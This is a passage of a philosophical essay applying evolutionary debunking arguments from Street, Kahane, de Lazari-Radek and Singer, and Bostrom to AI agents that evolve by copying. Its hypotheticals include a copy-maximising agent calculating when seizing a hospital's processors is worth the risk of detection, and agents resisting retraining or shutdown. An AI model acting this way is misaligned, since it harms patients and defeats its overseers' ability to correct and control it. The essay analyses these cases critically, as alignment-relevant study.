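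The two theories can also have opposite implications for what is good for the same agent, such as a descendant of the agents that accepted deletion to fund two copies. Selection preserved its willingness to be deleted because deletion produced more copies, so if selected functions determine its good, being deleted to fund copies is good for it. But if Rand is right and the agent's own life is that of the running copy, deletion destroys what makes anything else valuable to it. Whether the two new copies would go on to do anything worthwhile makes no difference under either theory, though it might reasonably matter to the agent's decision.

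## Street on whether selected agents have reason to keep their selected values

Charles Darwin thought that any social animal that became as intelligent as humans would develop a conscience, though not necessarily one like ours. In *The Descent of Man* (second edition, 1874), he imagines people raised under the same conditions as hive-bees. Unmarried women would think it "a sacred duty to kill their brothers", mothers would try to kill their fertile daughters, and nobody would think of interfering.

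Darwin explains conscience by the fact that some impulses last longer than others. The social instincts are always present, while hunger or anger passes and leaves only a faint memory. An animal that remembers following a passing impulse against its social instincts feels dissatisfied, and "ought" expresses that feeling. A sufficiently intelligent bee whose social instincts told it to kill its brothers would feel the same way after sparing one.

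Henry Sidgwick objected that a superior bee would surely look for a milder way to control the population. Darwin doubted it, since some human societies had limited their numbers by killing infant girls. Frances Power Cobbe feared that human virtue would end if people generally accepted his theory. Darwin replied that the bee's instincts serve the good of its community. Neither answer settles whether the bees would be right to kill. Darwin explains why they would feel a duty to do it, but someone could accept his explanation and still think they were making a terrible mistake.

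In *Moral Philosophy as Applied Science* (1986), the philosopher Michael Ruse and the biologist Edward O. Wilson deny that there is any moral truth for the bees to be mistaken about. They trace moral feelings to inherited biases in how the mind develops. For example, children who live closely together before about age six rarely feel strong sexual attraction to one another later, even if they are unrelated. An intelligent species with a different history would have different biases, and might sincerely regard cannibalism or killing one's parents as highly moral. They conclude that no moral principles exist apart from the nature of particular species.

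The prediction is plausible, but the conclusion doesn't follow from it. Two species could also disagree about the age of the universe, and at least one of them would be wrong. Ruse and Wilson's better argument is that objective moral truths are redundant because we would have the same moral beliefs even if none existed.

They also think we have little to fear from this kind of relativism, because human beings share roughly the same inherited biases and their moral codes tend to converge. This reasoning wouldn't apply to self-replicating AI agents. Two lineages that had evolved in different markets might have almost no values in common, even if the members of each lineage agreed with one another about everything.

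### The Darwinian dilemma

The philosopher Sharon Street turned the redundancy argument into a dilemma for moral realists, who hold that some evaluative claims are true whatever attitudes anyone has. *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value* (Street 2006) begins with the claim that selection has enormously influenced what human beings value. A creature that saw danger to its life as a reason to go ahead would soon die. People in nearly every culture think that their survival matters, that they owe more to their own children than to strangers, and that they should return favours. The opposite judgements are easy to imagine, but they are not among people's deepest and most widespread values.

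In Street's account, selection acted on basic tendencies to feel that a situation calls for a response, like the pull a bird may feel towards feeding its young, rather than directly on moral beliefs. Culture and reflection then built on these tendencies and sometimes opposed them. But if we had evolved more like lions, with males that felt called on to kill other males' cubs, our considered judgements would presumably be very different too. Street admits that her evolutionary story is speculative, and her philosophical argument depends on something roughly like it being true.

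Researchers could test this premise more directly for AI agents than for humans. Nobody can rerun human evolution, but researchers can keep every version of an AI lineage and run a second population without selection, as Pilgrim and colleagues did with their arithmetic agents. The premise would apply fully, though, only to agents whose values had changed through many generations of selection, which isn't true of current models.

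A realist who accepts the premise has to explain how selection is related to evaluative truth. One option is to say that they are unrelated. Street compares this to setting out for Bermuda and letting the wind and tides steer the boat, which would get there only by luck. If selection and evaluative truth are unrelated, most of our value judgements are probably false.

Street answers the natural objection that we can correct our values by reflecting on them. She argues that we can only assess a value by relying on other values. If the values we started with had no connection with the truth, reflection only compares unreliable judgements with other unreliable ones. It may make us more consistent without bringing us any closer to the truth.

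The realist's other option is to say that selection tracked the truth, so that our ancestors did better because they could see what they had reason to do. Derek Parfit suggested that selection might have favoured our ability to respond to reasons much as it favoured the cheetah's speed. Street treats this as a scientific hypothesis and compares it with a rival, which she calls the adaptive link account. On this account, a value spreads because it links a circumstance to a response that helps the creature leave more offspring, just as a Venus flytrap's mechanism links an insect's arrival to the trap's closing. The account can explain why parents think they ought to care for their children without assuming that they are right, because parents who think so tend to provide that care, and more of their children survive.

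Street thinks the adaptive link account is simpler, because it doesn't need any independent evaluative truths. She also thinks it is clearer. Noticing a fire helps us because fires burn, but it is much harder to explain how missing a purely moral truth would have harmed anyone's chances of leaving offspring. And the account explains more, including values that many people have come to reject. Humans have a deep tendency to treat outsiders worse than members of their own group. If outsiders don't deserve worse treatment, we can't explain this tendency by saying that grasping the truth helped our ancestors.

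*Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga 2015) argues that the three main objections to the tracking account are flawed. But it is hard to see what that account could add for AI agents in an artificial market. Once we know that the instruction "Silence is mandatory" saved tokens, we learn nothing more about why it spread by asking whether silence really was mandatory.

### Reasons that come from values

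Street escapes the dilemma by rejecting realism. *Constructivism about Reasons* (2008) sets out her alternative, on which something is a reason for an agent if the judgement that it is a reason withstands scrutiny from the standpoint of the agent's other values. *Towards a semantics for metanormative constructivism* (Schwartz and Velasco 2018) develops a similar idea into an account of what "ought" means, on which claims about what an agent ought to do are true because of the agent's practical commitments.

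An agent can still be wrong about its reasons. Suppose a woman wants above all to keep her teeth, and only a visit to the dentist will save them. If she thinks she has no reason to go, she is mistaken, because her own values imply that she does. She would be right only if her values were different.

On Street's view, creatures shaped by selection don't need luck to have many true beliefs about their reasons, because selection helped give them their values and truths about their reasons depend on those values. She holds that creatures began to value things before anything was valuable.

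This provides an indirect way of getting from selection to what an agent ought to do:

1. Selection makes value V common among agents that copy themselves.
2. What an agent has reason to do follows from the values it already holds.
3. So an agent that holds V has reason to act on it, unless its other values count against doing so.

The second line is the bridge premise, and no fact about selection establishes it. If it is true, the agent has the same reasons whether V was selected for, written in by an engineer, or drifted into the lineage by chance.

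The argument also gives an agent that lacks V no reason to adopt it. On Street's view, the helpers still have good reason to help strangers even as their numbers fall, because they care about helping strangers. If they also want helpers to exist in the future, the decline is a reason to look for a way of helping that reduces their numbers less.

Even an agent that holds V may have reason to give it up. People who learn that evolution gave them a bias against outsiders often try to resist it, because it conflicts with their sense of fairness. If an AI agent cared about its users, and its lineage had gradually acquired a desire for more copies, the agent might conclude that it should resist that desire.

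An agent's values may not always settle whether it has reason to keep the ones selection gave it. *Constructivism and the Problem of Normative Indeterminacy* argues that when an agent's judgements conflict, constructivists must say, implausibly, that it has no reason to choose any of its options. Suppose developers trained an agent to accept being switched off, and selection later gave its descendants an equally strong desire to keep running. If nothing else in a descendant's outlook favours either value, Street's theory may not determine what the descendant should do. Agents with such conflicts seem more likely than perfectly coherent ones, at least in the early generations.

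### An agent that values only copying itself

But suppose that selection has produced a coherent agent that values only the number of copies in its lineage, and that it has no false beliefs that affect its decision. There are 1,000 copies, and it could make another 200 by taking over processors that a hospital needs. What reason does it have not to take them?

If the hospital notices, operators will delete the whole lineage. With a 30% chance of detection, taking the processors leaves an expected 840 copies (70% of 1,200), which is fewer than the agent has now, so it has reason to leave the hospital alone. With a 5% chance, the expected number is 1,140, so it has reason to take them. The break-even chance is about 17%. This calculation leaves out the harm to patients, and on Street's view the agent makes no mistake in ignoring it, because none of the agent's values gives it a reason to care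 about their suffering.

So the agent has only strategic reasons to stop. People could give it such reasons by monitoring it better, threatening to delete it or offering it computing time in exchange for staying away, but describing the patients wouldn't by itself give it a reason.

Having reason to copy is also different from having reason to go on valuing copying. Suppose the operators offer to retrain the whole lineage to care about users for their own sake, and promise to run 1,500 copies instead of 1,000 because they would trust such agents more. If the agent wants as many descendants as possible, whatever they value, it ought to accept by its own standards. Its descendants would then have reason to help users, even when this meant having fewer copies. If the agent wants copies that share its present values, it ought to refuse. Selection gave the agent its desire to copy, but whether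 it has reason to keep that desire depends on exactly what the desire is for.

### Coherent eccentrics

Street accepts conclusions like these even when they are disturbing. *In Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009) discusses ideally coherent eccentrics, imaginary agents whose values are bizarre but who make no factual mistakes and don't contradict themselves. One is a version of the Roman emperor Caligula who wants to torture people for fun. If his other values don't count against torturing them, on her view he has conclusive reason to do it.

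The title refers to an example of Parfit's, in which a man cares about his pleasures and pains in the usual way, except that he is indifferent to what will happen to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over mild pain on Wednesday. Parfit took this to be clearly irrational. Street thinks we find the example convincing partly because we haven't imagined it in enough detail. As Richard Chappell explains in his reply, *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), she considers a version in which the man's preferences change at midnight, so that on Tuesday he bitterly regrets his choice. His earlier and later selves are then in effect in conflict, and it is no longer obvious that we are judging a single agent with one strange preference.

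Copied agents could be in a similar position. An agent might start a copy for an hour's work and want it deleted afterwards, while the copy, once running, wants to continue. If their values differ, then under constructivism the two agents have different reasons, and the theory doesn't settle what the lineage as a whole has reason to do.

Street similarly points out that real cruel people usually care about other things, such as their friends, their reputation or how they would like to see themselves, and that these may give them reason to stop. A perfectly coherent Caligula would be so unlike them that we can't rely on our ordinary reactions to cruelty to judge him. The copying agent arguably makes her argument easier to accept, because we don't have to picture it as a person who has lost all sympathy.

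Many people will still think that the victims' pain is a reason for Caligula to stop, whatever he cares about. They can reasonably treat the example as evidence against constructivism. Street can answer that creatures with our history would believe this whether or not it was true. But that answer relies on the Darwinian dilemma, so it is only as strong as her case against the realists' replies to it.

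### Would the agent be mistaken?

David Enoch, a realist, replied to the dilemma in *The Epistemological Challenge to Metanormative Realism* (2010). He accepts that our values did not spread because they were true, but denies that this makes their truth a lucky accident. A third factor could explain why the judgements that selection favoured tend to be true. Suppose that survival, or whatever selection tends to promote, is at least somewhat good. Selection favoured judgements that helped our ancestors survive, such as the judgement that they should protect their children, so many of those judgements would be true.

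Street objects that Enoch has assumed the kind of value judgement she was asking realists to justify. Russ Shafer-Landau, another realist, argued in 2012 that it is unfair to forbid realists to rely on any value judgements at all. We couldn't show that our eyes are reliable either if we weren't allowed to use anything we had learned by looking.

The comparison with eyesight partly supports Enoch, since nobody can defend all their beliefs without relying on some of them. But the two cases differ in a way that matters to Street. The best explanation of why eyes evolved is that seeing predators helped animals avoid them, so the accuracy of their vision is part of the explanation. The truth of our values has no such role in Enoch's account. He shows that if survival is good, realists can explain why many of our values are correct, but he gives no independent evidence that survival is good.

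The copying agent can give the same reply. It can assume that more copies are good, observe that selection favoured judgements that led to more copies, and conclude that its judgements are reliable. Enoch's premise that survival is somewhat good might partly support the agent. Enoch can still say that the agent is wrong to think that nothing else matters. That seems right to most of us, but the third factor doesn't show it, because the error is in the agent's starting assumption and the rest of its argument is as good as ours.

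Skarsaune (2011), in *Darwin and moral realism*, argues that Street's dilemma adds nothing to the doubts about moral knowledge that realists already had. His argument uses a single normative claim, roughly that pleasure is usually good and pain usually bad. If the claim is true, he argues, realists can accept one side of the dilemma, and if it is false, they can accept the other. This protects realism from refutation by evolutionary history, but we still need some other way to find out whether the claim is true.

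According to Chappell's *Moral Lottery* (2011), we should judge how reliable an alien species is about morality by looking at its actual judgements. If the aliens care about the wellbeing of other sentient beings, we can be fairly confident that they are on the right track, however they came to be that way. This is sensible advice for deciding which AI agents to trust with a hospital. But the copying agent could judge us in the same way, and it would conclude that we spend far too much computing time on the sick. A realist holds that at least one side must be wrong, but neither side can use this method to find out which unless it already accepts most of what it is trying to prove.

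In *Darwinian Skepticism about Moral Realism* (2008), David Copp defends a naturalistic form of realism on which the true moral code is roughly the one that would best meet a society's needs, including cooperation among its members and peace with its neighbours. Selection favoured cooperative dispositions in our ancestors, so on his view their moral beliefs came close to the truth without anyone having to perceive a mysterious moral fact.

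Street asks what makes it true that morality consists in meeting these needs. She had distinguished two kinds of naturalism in her 2006 paper. Suppose Ann's good consists in living a long time because she would want this if she were fully informed. If her values changed enough, her good would change with them, so this view counts as antirealist in Street's sense. A realist has to say that a long life would be good for Ann whatever she came to value, and then explain how creatures shaped by selection could have discovered this. The same applies to Copp's claim about the needs of societies.

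His theory's implications for the cases that matter here are also uncertain. An agent that takes over a hospital's processors breaks a code that human society needs. But if the agent's lineage counts as a separate society, the correct code for that lineage is the one that serves the lineage's own needs. Unless those needs include peace with humans, that code might permit the takeover, just as Darwin's bees might be right to kill their brothers.

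Another common reply to Street is that her argument proves too much. As the philosopher Selim Berker describes this reply in his handout *Epistemic Companions-in-Guilt and Street's Darwinian Dilemma* (2011), if evolution undermines realism about reasons for action, it also undermines realism about reasons for belief, and it seems crazy to say that what we have reason to believe depends on our attitudes. Street has been willing to extend her antirealism to reasons for belief. This is less damaging than it sounds for an agent with any aims at all. Even an agent that wants only to copy itself needs to know whether its weight file is damaged, so it has reason to follow the evidence about that. It is harder to say why it should follow the evidence about matters that will never affect its copying.

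### Does agency commit an agent to others?

Kantians agree with Street that reasons depend on an agent's standpoint, but they think every agent's standpoint includes a commitment to morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructivism in Metaethics* describes the Kantian form of constructivism as the most ambitious, because it grounds moral obligations in rational agency and so makes them binding on all rational beings. If the Kantians are right, an agent that values only copying itself is making a mistake that it could discover without learning any moral facts from outside its own standpoint.

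Christine Korsgaard gives the best-known version of the argument in *The Sources of Normativity* (1996). A reflective agent can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. To answer, it needs some conception of itself that it values, for example as a parent or a doctor. It could give up any one of these roles but not all of them, because then it would have no reason to do anything. So it must also value what makes it need such roles, which is its own nature as a reflective agent. Korsgaard calls this its humanity. She then argues that reasons are essentially public, something agents can share, so an agent can't treat its own humanity as a source of reasons while ignoring everyone else's.

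Street replied in *Coming to Terms with Contingency* (2012) that nothing so substantial follows from agency alone. Every agent must take some things to be reasons and accept certain connections between them, such as the connection between an end and the means it knows to be necessary. But these formal requirements don't determine its ends. A coherent agent whose end is to copy itself can meet all of them. It values its ability to reflect because this helps it make copies, and it would give up that ability if doing so produced enough copies.

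Even if the copier had to value its own agency as an end in itself, it could still refuse to value ours. A striker has reason to score and the goalkeeper has reason to stop her, yet each can understand the other's reason without sharing it. Korsgaard's claim that reasons are public is meant to rule out living one's whole life this way, but understanding what someone has reason to do seems different from having reason to help them do it.

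*Agency, Shmagency* (Enoch, 2006) raises another difficulty for her argument. Even if being an agent involves respect for others, something could be a "shmagent", which is very like an agent but lacks this commitment. We would then need to explain why it should care that it isn't an agent. Kantians reply that nobody can ask for a reason without already being an agent. That may be true of anyone who takes part in the discussion, but a lineage can be selected without taking part. If shmagents copy themselves faster than agents do, they will spread, and the Kantian argument won't apply to them.

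### What other people have reason to do

Even if the copier has no reason to stop, we can have reason to stop it. On Street's view, our reasons follow from our values. The hospital's staff care about their patients, so they have reason to protect the processors and shut the copier down. They don't first need to show that it has made a mistake. But if Street is right, they can't accuse it of overlooking a reason that it has.

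Realists and Kantians can make that accusation, but it may not help the patients. A coherent copier that heard it would be no more likely to leave the hospital alone unless it already cared about being right in this sense. The disagreement matters more in practice to anyone who hopes that greater intelligence will make AI agents morally better. Hendrycks thought this hope too uncertain to rely on. If Street is right, the hope has no basis in the copier's case. Nothing in the copier's values would let it work out that patients matter, so greater intelligence would only make it better at copying.

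The people who set the selection pressures choose them before the resulting values exist. Suppose that fines for errors and charges for tokens would each eventually breed agents that sincerely valued what the rule rewarded, which goes beyond what Pilgrim and colleagues found. Agents bred under the fines would have reason to check their answers, and agents bred under the charges would have reason to keep theirs short. Neither fact gives a company a reason to prefer one rule over the other. If Street is right, the company's reasons depend on its own values, and if the realists are right, they depend on something other than the agents' approval.

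The company also could not justify its choice afterwards by asking the agents, because the careful population would approve of the fines and the silent population would approve of the token price. Similarly, none of Darwin's bees would think of interfering with the killing.

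## De Lazari-Radek and Singer on selection as a reason to distrust egoism

Street used the influence of selection on human values to attack moral realism as a whole. Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek and Peter Singer, two utilitarians who want to keep realism, accept much of what she says about selection but apply it to particular beliefs. They argue that it undermines belief in egoism but not belief in impartial benevolence. If they are right, people who argue from selection to egoism are mistaken, because selection's tendency to produce that belief is a reason to trust it less.

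### Sidgwick's dualism

Henry Sidgwick spent much of *The Methods of Ethics* (1874) looking for principles that a careful thinker would find self-evident, and he ended up with two that he couldn't give up. According to rational egoism, each person has most reason to do whatever is best for themselves. This is in effect ethical egoism, since Sidgwick usually treated "What ought I to do?" and "What is it rational to do?" as the same question. According to the principle of universal benevolence, one person's good matters no more than anyone else's from the point of view of the universe, so each person ought to do what is best for everyone.

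In an example from Parfit, you can save either yourself or a stranger after a shipwreck. Suppose you would live another twenty happy years and the stranger would live another twenty-five. Egoism requires you to save yourself, while benevolence requires you to save the stranger. Sidgwick could find no mistake in either principle, so he concluded that following either must be rational and that there is no rational basis for choosing between them when they conflict. He called this the dualism of practical reason, and it drove him close to despair about his whole project.

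Parfit and the Oxford philosopher Roger Crisp have suggested a less drastic view, that both principles give us reasons and neither always outweighs the other. Singer and de Lazari-Radek (2016), in *Doing Our Best for Hedonistic Utilitarianism*, accept that this is less damaging than Sidgwick's dualism, but object that it would still let a person sometimes act wrongly without going against any decisive reason. They hold that we always have most reason to do what is impartially best, so you should save the stranger.

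### When to trust an intuition

The argument for this view comes from de Lazari-Radek and Singer (2012), in *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. They propose three conditions for thinking that an intuition is reliable:

1. People who reflect on it carefully find it self-evident.
2. Other careful thinkers have reached it independently.
3. There is no plausible explanation of it as the product of evolution or of some other process that doesn't track the truth.

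Sidgwick thought both of his principles met the first condition, and both have had able defenders. De Lazari-Radek and Singer use the third condition to choose between them. Creatures that put special weight on their own survival left more descendants, so we would expect people to find their own good especially important whether or not it is. Helping strangers who will never return the help usually lowers fitness, so selection doesn't explain why anyone would believe in universal benevolence.

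De Lazari-Radek and Singer explain why people nevertheless believe in benevolence by arguing that reason evolved as a package. Reasoning helped our ancestors solve practical problems, and selection could not easily produce that ability without also producing the ability to do advanced mathematics and to grasp moral truths. On this account, our ability to recognise that benevolence is right has the same sort of origin as our ability to prove theorems about infinite sets, although neither helped our ancestors survive.

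### The form of a debunking argument

The philosopher Guy Kahane (2011), in *Evolutionary Debunking Arguments*, gives the general form of such reasoning:

1. Causal premise: a process X explains why someone believes that P.
2. Epistemic premise: X does not track the truth about P.
3. So that person's belief that P is unjustified.

*Evolutionary debunking and value alignment* (Dale and Saad 2024) adapts an example from the philosopher Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then you discover that someone gave you a pill designed to make you believe it. You should stop relying on the belief, but you shouldn't conclude that it is false. One species of baobab does in fact grow wild in Australia. Similarly, a debunking argument can at most remove a reason for believing egoism, and can't show that egoism is false.

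Kahane stresses that the causal premise is a strong claim. It requires that the process explain the belief so fully that it leaves no room for evidence or good reasoning. Every belief has causes, and many have nothing to do with its truth. Einstein might never have taken up physics if he had been a better musician, but that doesn't discredit relativity, because he also had evidence for it.

We can express the same idea with probabilities, though Kahane doesn't. The odds that a claim is true, after we learn that someone is convinced of it, are

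odds before × (chance of the conviction if the claim is true ÷ chance of the conviction if it is false)

If selection would convince 95% of agents of egoism whether egoism is true or false, the ratio of the two probabilities is 1, and the agents' conviction doesn't change the odds that egoism is true. By contrast, if a process would convince 90% of agents of a claim when it was true and only 30% when it was false, their conviction would triple the odds that the claim is true.

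Two of Kahane's other points matter for AI agents. He argues that a belief is no better justified if it spread by genetic drift instead of selection, since drift is even more like tossing a coin. Values that fade or spread by chance in a lineage of copied models would therefore be no better supported than selected ones. He also points out that debunking arguments assume an objective truth that the process behind our beliefs could lead us away from. If our reasons depend on our own values, as Street believes, selection can't have misled us about them in this way.

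### Does selection explain egoism?

Crisp objected that evolution would not produce egoists. He expected it to favour something more like concern for one's family. The biologist J. B. S. Haldane is supposed to have joked that he would lay down his life for two brothers or eight cousins, the break-even point under Hamilton's rule. An egoist who cared little for his cousins would not die for any number of them. Crisp therefore argued that selection explains pure egoism no better than it explains pure benevolence, and that both might be extensions of attitudes we have inherited.

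Kahane (2014), in *Evolution and Impartiality*, adds that de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument may not count against egoism itself. Selection plausibly explains why we think we have reason to look after ourselves, but utilitarians also think we have such a reason, since each person's good is part of everyone's good. Selection may also explain why we give our own good priority. But egoism is the much odder claim that only our own good gives us any reason at all, and few people have ever believed it.

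Singer and de Lazari-Radek concede that we should not expect selection to favour egoism as such. They reply that egoism still differs from benevolence, because looking after yourself normally raises your fitness, while sacrificing your own interests to help strangers normally lowers it. A person who saves her own life can have more children or help the ones she has.

This reply works against the belief that one's own good deserves priority, which egoism depends on. It works less well against an egoist who claims to have reached egoism by reflection. That egoist can say that selection gave us a rough concern for ourselves and our families, and reason then showed us that the concern for families was a mistake. De Lazari-Radek and Singer defend benevolence in much the same way, but they treat a different part of what selection gave us as the mistake.

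Crisp has since moved some way towards them. Crisp (2025), in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*, imagines two planets. People on one will throw away something valuable for no reason, and people on the other are unselfish, putting no weight on whether a benefit goes to themselves. He doubts the wasteful people's rationality more readily than the unselfish people's. He also thinks egoism depends on a view of personal identity that may not survive reflection. These are good reasons to take benevolence more seriously, but neither depends on how selection works.

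### Does the lack of an explanation support benevolence?

In a blog post, *Lazari-Radek and Singer on the Objectivity of Ethics*, Hauskeller (2015) accepts that we should be wary of beliefs that selection would have given us whether or not they were true. But he denies that lacking an evolutionary explanation makes a belief more reliable. If reason evolved as a package because parts of it were useful, belief in benevolence may be a by-product, which would explain the belief without supposing that it is true.

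The opening example supports him. Selection explains the values of a lineage that harasses strangers no better than it explains the values of the helpers, and that is no reason to think harassment is right. De Lazari-Radek and Singer can answer that harassment fails their other two conditions, since careful thinkers do not find it self-evident that harassment is right. But then those two conditions have to provide all the positive support, and many careful thinkers, including Sidgwick, have found egoism self-evident too.

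De Lazari-Radek and Singer claim that benevolence is widely endorsed, citing thinkers from Judaism, Christianity, Confucianism, Buddhism and Hinduism. Crisp replies that these traditions mostly base duties on social roles and reciprocity, which is very different from counting everyone equally, and that they often regard some self-love as reasonable or even required.

Kahane also doubts that benevolence is free of evolutionary influence. Suppose a man feels driven to count the blades of grass in his garden, and someone tells him that because his garden isn't special, he ought to count all the grass in the world. If counting grass is pointless, it is just as pointless everywhere. Likewise, if selection discredits our concern for family and friends, extending that concern to everyone doesn't make it more credible. A utilitarian can reply that benevolence isn't an extension of that concern and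 that reason grasps it directly, but it is hard to see how the history of the belief could establish this.

### The badness of pain

Kahane makes a more serious objection in a later paper. He grants, for the sake of argument, that selection explains partiality but not benevolence. Even so, the principle of benevolence doesn't specify what is good for anyone, as de Lazari-Radek and Singer admit. A utilitarian has to add that suffering is bad, and selection explains that belief about as easily as any, as Spencer's argument about creatures that enjoy injury suggests.

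If the argument discredits partiality, it also seems to discredit the belief that suffering is bad. Kahane thinks the views of well-being most likely to survive it would be ones that identify well-being with something like the ascetic contemplation of philosophical truths or celibate communion with God. A utilitarian who accepted the first of these would care equally about everyone's contemplation but would not care about their suffering.

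De Lazari-Radek and Singer wrote in 2012 that if selection could explain every theory of well-being, this would only show that none had an advantage over the others in this respect. Kahane replies with the example of a cult whose members disagree about why their leader is great. If they learn that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them, they shouldn't go back to arguing about which of his qualities is the greatest.

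Kahane considers several ways to rescue the belief about suffering, and finds that each also rescues partiality:

- A utilitarian might deny that selection explains the belief. But an egoist can't pursue her own good without some idea of what it is, so selection could only have favoured self-concern together with a dislike of pain.
- A utilitarian might say that reason independently confirms that pain is bad. But many people think reason confirms that they owe more to their own children. *Human altruism, evolution and moral philosophy* (2017) argues more generally that a purely causal account of our moral beliefs is incomplete if we sometimes hold them because we recognise a moral fact.
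- A utilitarian might start from the conviction that pain is bad and use it to explain why selection led us to a true belief, as Skarsaune does. A defender of partiality can start from a conviction about families in the same way.
- A utilitarian might give up realism. That removes the threat to the belief about pain, but it also removes the threat to egoism.

Aubé Beaudoin (2015) raises a related difficulty in *La réponse naturelle*. On de Lazari-Radek and Singer's account, it is luck that some of the judgements selection favoured are also true.

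A more promising answer is that we know pain is bad because we feel it. Nobody feels as directly that her own pain matters more than a stranger's, so this would give utilitarians the difference they need between the two beliefs. Kahane doubts this answer in a footnote. He says introspection may show us what pain is like, but selection would also make us believe that the feeling was bad, so we can't easily tell whether we are relying on introspection or on that selected belief. He also notes that knowing a moral truth this way has little to do with the general power of reason that de Lazari-Radek and Singer appeal to. This criticism of their paper is fair, though a utilitarian could accept it and rely on experience for the badness of pain and on reason for impartiality.

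In their 2016 article, Singer and de Lazari-Radek reply to Crisp, Parfit and the philosopher Brad Hooker, and call their own argument "persuasive but not decisive". They combine it with an older argument of Parfit's. An egoist usually agrees that pain next year is as bad as pain today. Parfit asks why, if it makes no difference *when* a pain occurs, it should make a difference *who* feels it. The egoist can answer that people are separate in a way that the days of one life are not, and Parfit came to think that his argument had some force but was not conclusive. But Parfit's argument doesn't depend on selection, so Kahane's dilemma doesn't affect it.

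### What selected AI agents could learn from this

De Lazari-Radek and Singer, like Kahane, wrote about human beings. Extending the argument to AI agents that have evolved by copying is an inference from what they say, and it assumes that such agents would have convictions about what they ought to do.

Suppose that unrelated agents have competed for computing time over thousands of generations, and that a million of them now believe that each agent ought to serve only its own good. If agents with this belief got more computing time whether or not it was true, their conviction is no evidence for egoism, however many of them share it. Parfit likewise argued that if all human beings would have an attitude even if it were unjustified, the fact that they all have it can't justify it. Copies also fail the condition about independent agreement, because a million agents that inherited a belief from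 one ancestor in effect count as one witness.

Suppose instead that copies of the same agent mostly work with one another. By Alger and Weibull's result, selection would then favour agents that act much as they would want every copy to act. These agents might come to believe that no copy's good matters more than another's. Selection would explain this belief as easily as it explains selfishness among unrelated competitors, so by the same reasoning the agents' belief is no evidence for impartiality.

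Selection in such a lineage favours agents that accept deletion when it makes more copies possible, so it tends to remove egoists. If an agent there came to believe in egoism by careful reflection, selection wouldn't explain its belief, just as de Lazari-Radek and Singer claim that selection doesn't explain belief in benevolence among humans. Their argument therefore counts against whichever belief selection would have produced in a given population, which need not be egoism.

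Impartiality among copies is also much narrower than universal benevolence, because it excludes other lineages and human beings. An agent that cared about them too would go beyond what selection favoured, though Kahane's grass-counter shows why that might not be enough to justify its concern. If the agents couldn't tell copies from strangers, selection could produce concern for every agent they met, and an outsider might easily mistake that concern for an insight into Sidgwick's problem.

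The epistemic premise is less certain when people do the selecting. If engineers keep the agents that treat patients well because they have good reason to think that patients matter, selection may track the truth about as well as the engineers do. It does not do so if they keep those agents only because hospitals pay more for them.

An egoistic agent could accept all this without changing its behaviour. As Hauskeller says of people, someone who wants to survive can sensibly go on looking after himself without believing it is objectively true that he should. The agent would have lost one argument for egoism, but it would not have gained a reason to care about anything else.

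### Debunking and the choice of values for AI

In a working paper for Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, Michael Dale and Bradford Saad ask how debunking arguments affect alignment, the problem of making AI systems act on appropriate values. They discuss AI systems that people design, not ones that evolve by copying. Engineers often plan to align AI with human preferences. If selection has made some of those preferences unreliable, such as a bias towards one's own group, an AI that copied them faithfully would have the same fault.

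In the worst case, the argument discredits all our values and leaves nobody able to say what AI should be aligned with. Dale and Saad point out that engineers can't avoid this problem by telling an AI to follow whatever moral theory is true, because the judgement that this is the right instruction is itself under suspicion. They regard such sweeping arguments as the least plausible kind. A narrower one could still matter. For example, if humans are prejudiced against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation available to our ancestors, that would weaken the case for ignoring those minds' preferences when choosing an AI's values.

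A capable AI might also come across these arguments by itself. If it first met them after training, it could abandon values that its developers had tested carefully. Removing every mention of the arguments from its training data probably wouldn't prevent this, because the premises are scattered through human writing and a good reasoner could put them together. Training it to respond to them is also risky, because an AI that had learned to reject prejudice against outsiders might go on to reject the importance of friends and family. It might also notice that its values came from people who were products of selection, and who often shape others' values in ways that have little to do with truth.

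Dale and Saad recommend AI systems that err toward changing their values too little in response to such arguments, and that let people correct them later, because a mistaken change could make almost any powerful AI dangerous, whereas a correct one wouldn't by itself make a dangerous AI safe. This caution is sensible for an AI that starts with decent values. But in a lineage that competition had already made selfish, it would help preserve the selfishness, and people would have to rely on being able to correct it.

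Dale and Saad also suggest giving power to a parliament of AIs with different outlooks, which could act only when most or all of its members agreed. An argument that misled one member would be less likely to mislead the rest. As a test, researchers could present the members with invented evidence that the belief that early death is bad has an evolutionary origin that discredits it, and then ask them to vote on killing a fictional person for a slightly larger budget. Dale and Saad admit that doing nothing when members disagree would be a bad policy for an AI driving on a motorway. Their toy version consists of three instances of one language model, adjusted to argue as a utilitarian, a deontologist (who thinks some acts are wrong even when they have the best results) and a defender of common sense. If all three inherited the same mistake from the original model, a unanimous vote would be no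 safer than one member's vote.

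## Bostrom and Hanson on whether to adopt the values that win

De Lazari-Radek and Singer ask whether selection should make us doubt a belief. But a belief can be beyond doubt and still disappear, if the agents that hold it grow more slowly than their rivals. Anyone who holds a losing value and cares about the long run therefore has a practical choice between changing the value and trying to change the competition so that the value survives.

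### Bostrom's uninhabited society

In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Nick Bostrom, then a philosopher at Oxford, argued for changing the competition. He thinks evolution's progress from bacteria to us is poor evidence for the common assumption that it will go on producing beings at least as worthwhile as we are. Only lineages that produced intelligent life contain observers, so any observers would see such progress in their past even if most lineages never produced intelligent life.

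Bostrom describes two ways in which competition could produce increasingly intelligent systems while removing everything we care about. In one, human minds run as software, and people gradually replace parts of their minds with standard modules that do the same work better, much as firms hire outside accountants. If consciousness depends on how the parts of a human mind fit together, these replacements could eliminate it. The result would be a technologically very advanced society with nobody whose welfare mattered.

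In the other scenario, the agents are still conscious but have given up humour, games, art, love and idle conversation. These helped our ancestors find mates and allies. In an economy of copied minds, an agent that did dull work all the time might earn more, and so pay for more copies.

Bostrom wants to save the agents he calls eudaemonic, after the Greek word for flourishing. He considers the hope that their pleasures might help them compete by signaling their abilities. A peacock's tail shows that the bird is healthy enough to carry it, and a talent for jokes may similarly show that a mind works well. But he points out that future agents might have easier and more reliable ways to check one another's abilities, in which case joking would use resources without helping them compete.

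Bostrom also distinguishes two ways eudaemonic agents could lose. They might die out, or they might keep everything they own while other agents grow so much faster that the eudaemonic share of the world's resources becomes tiny. Secure property rights would protect them from extinction but not from becoming a small minority.

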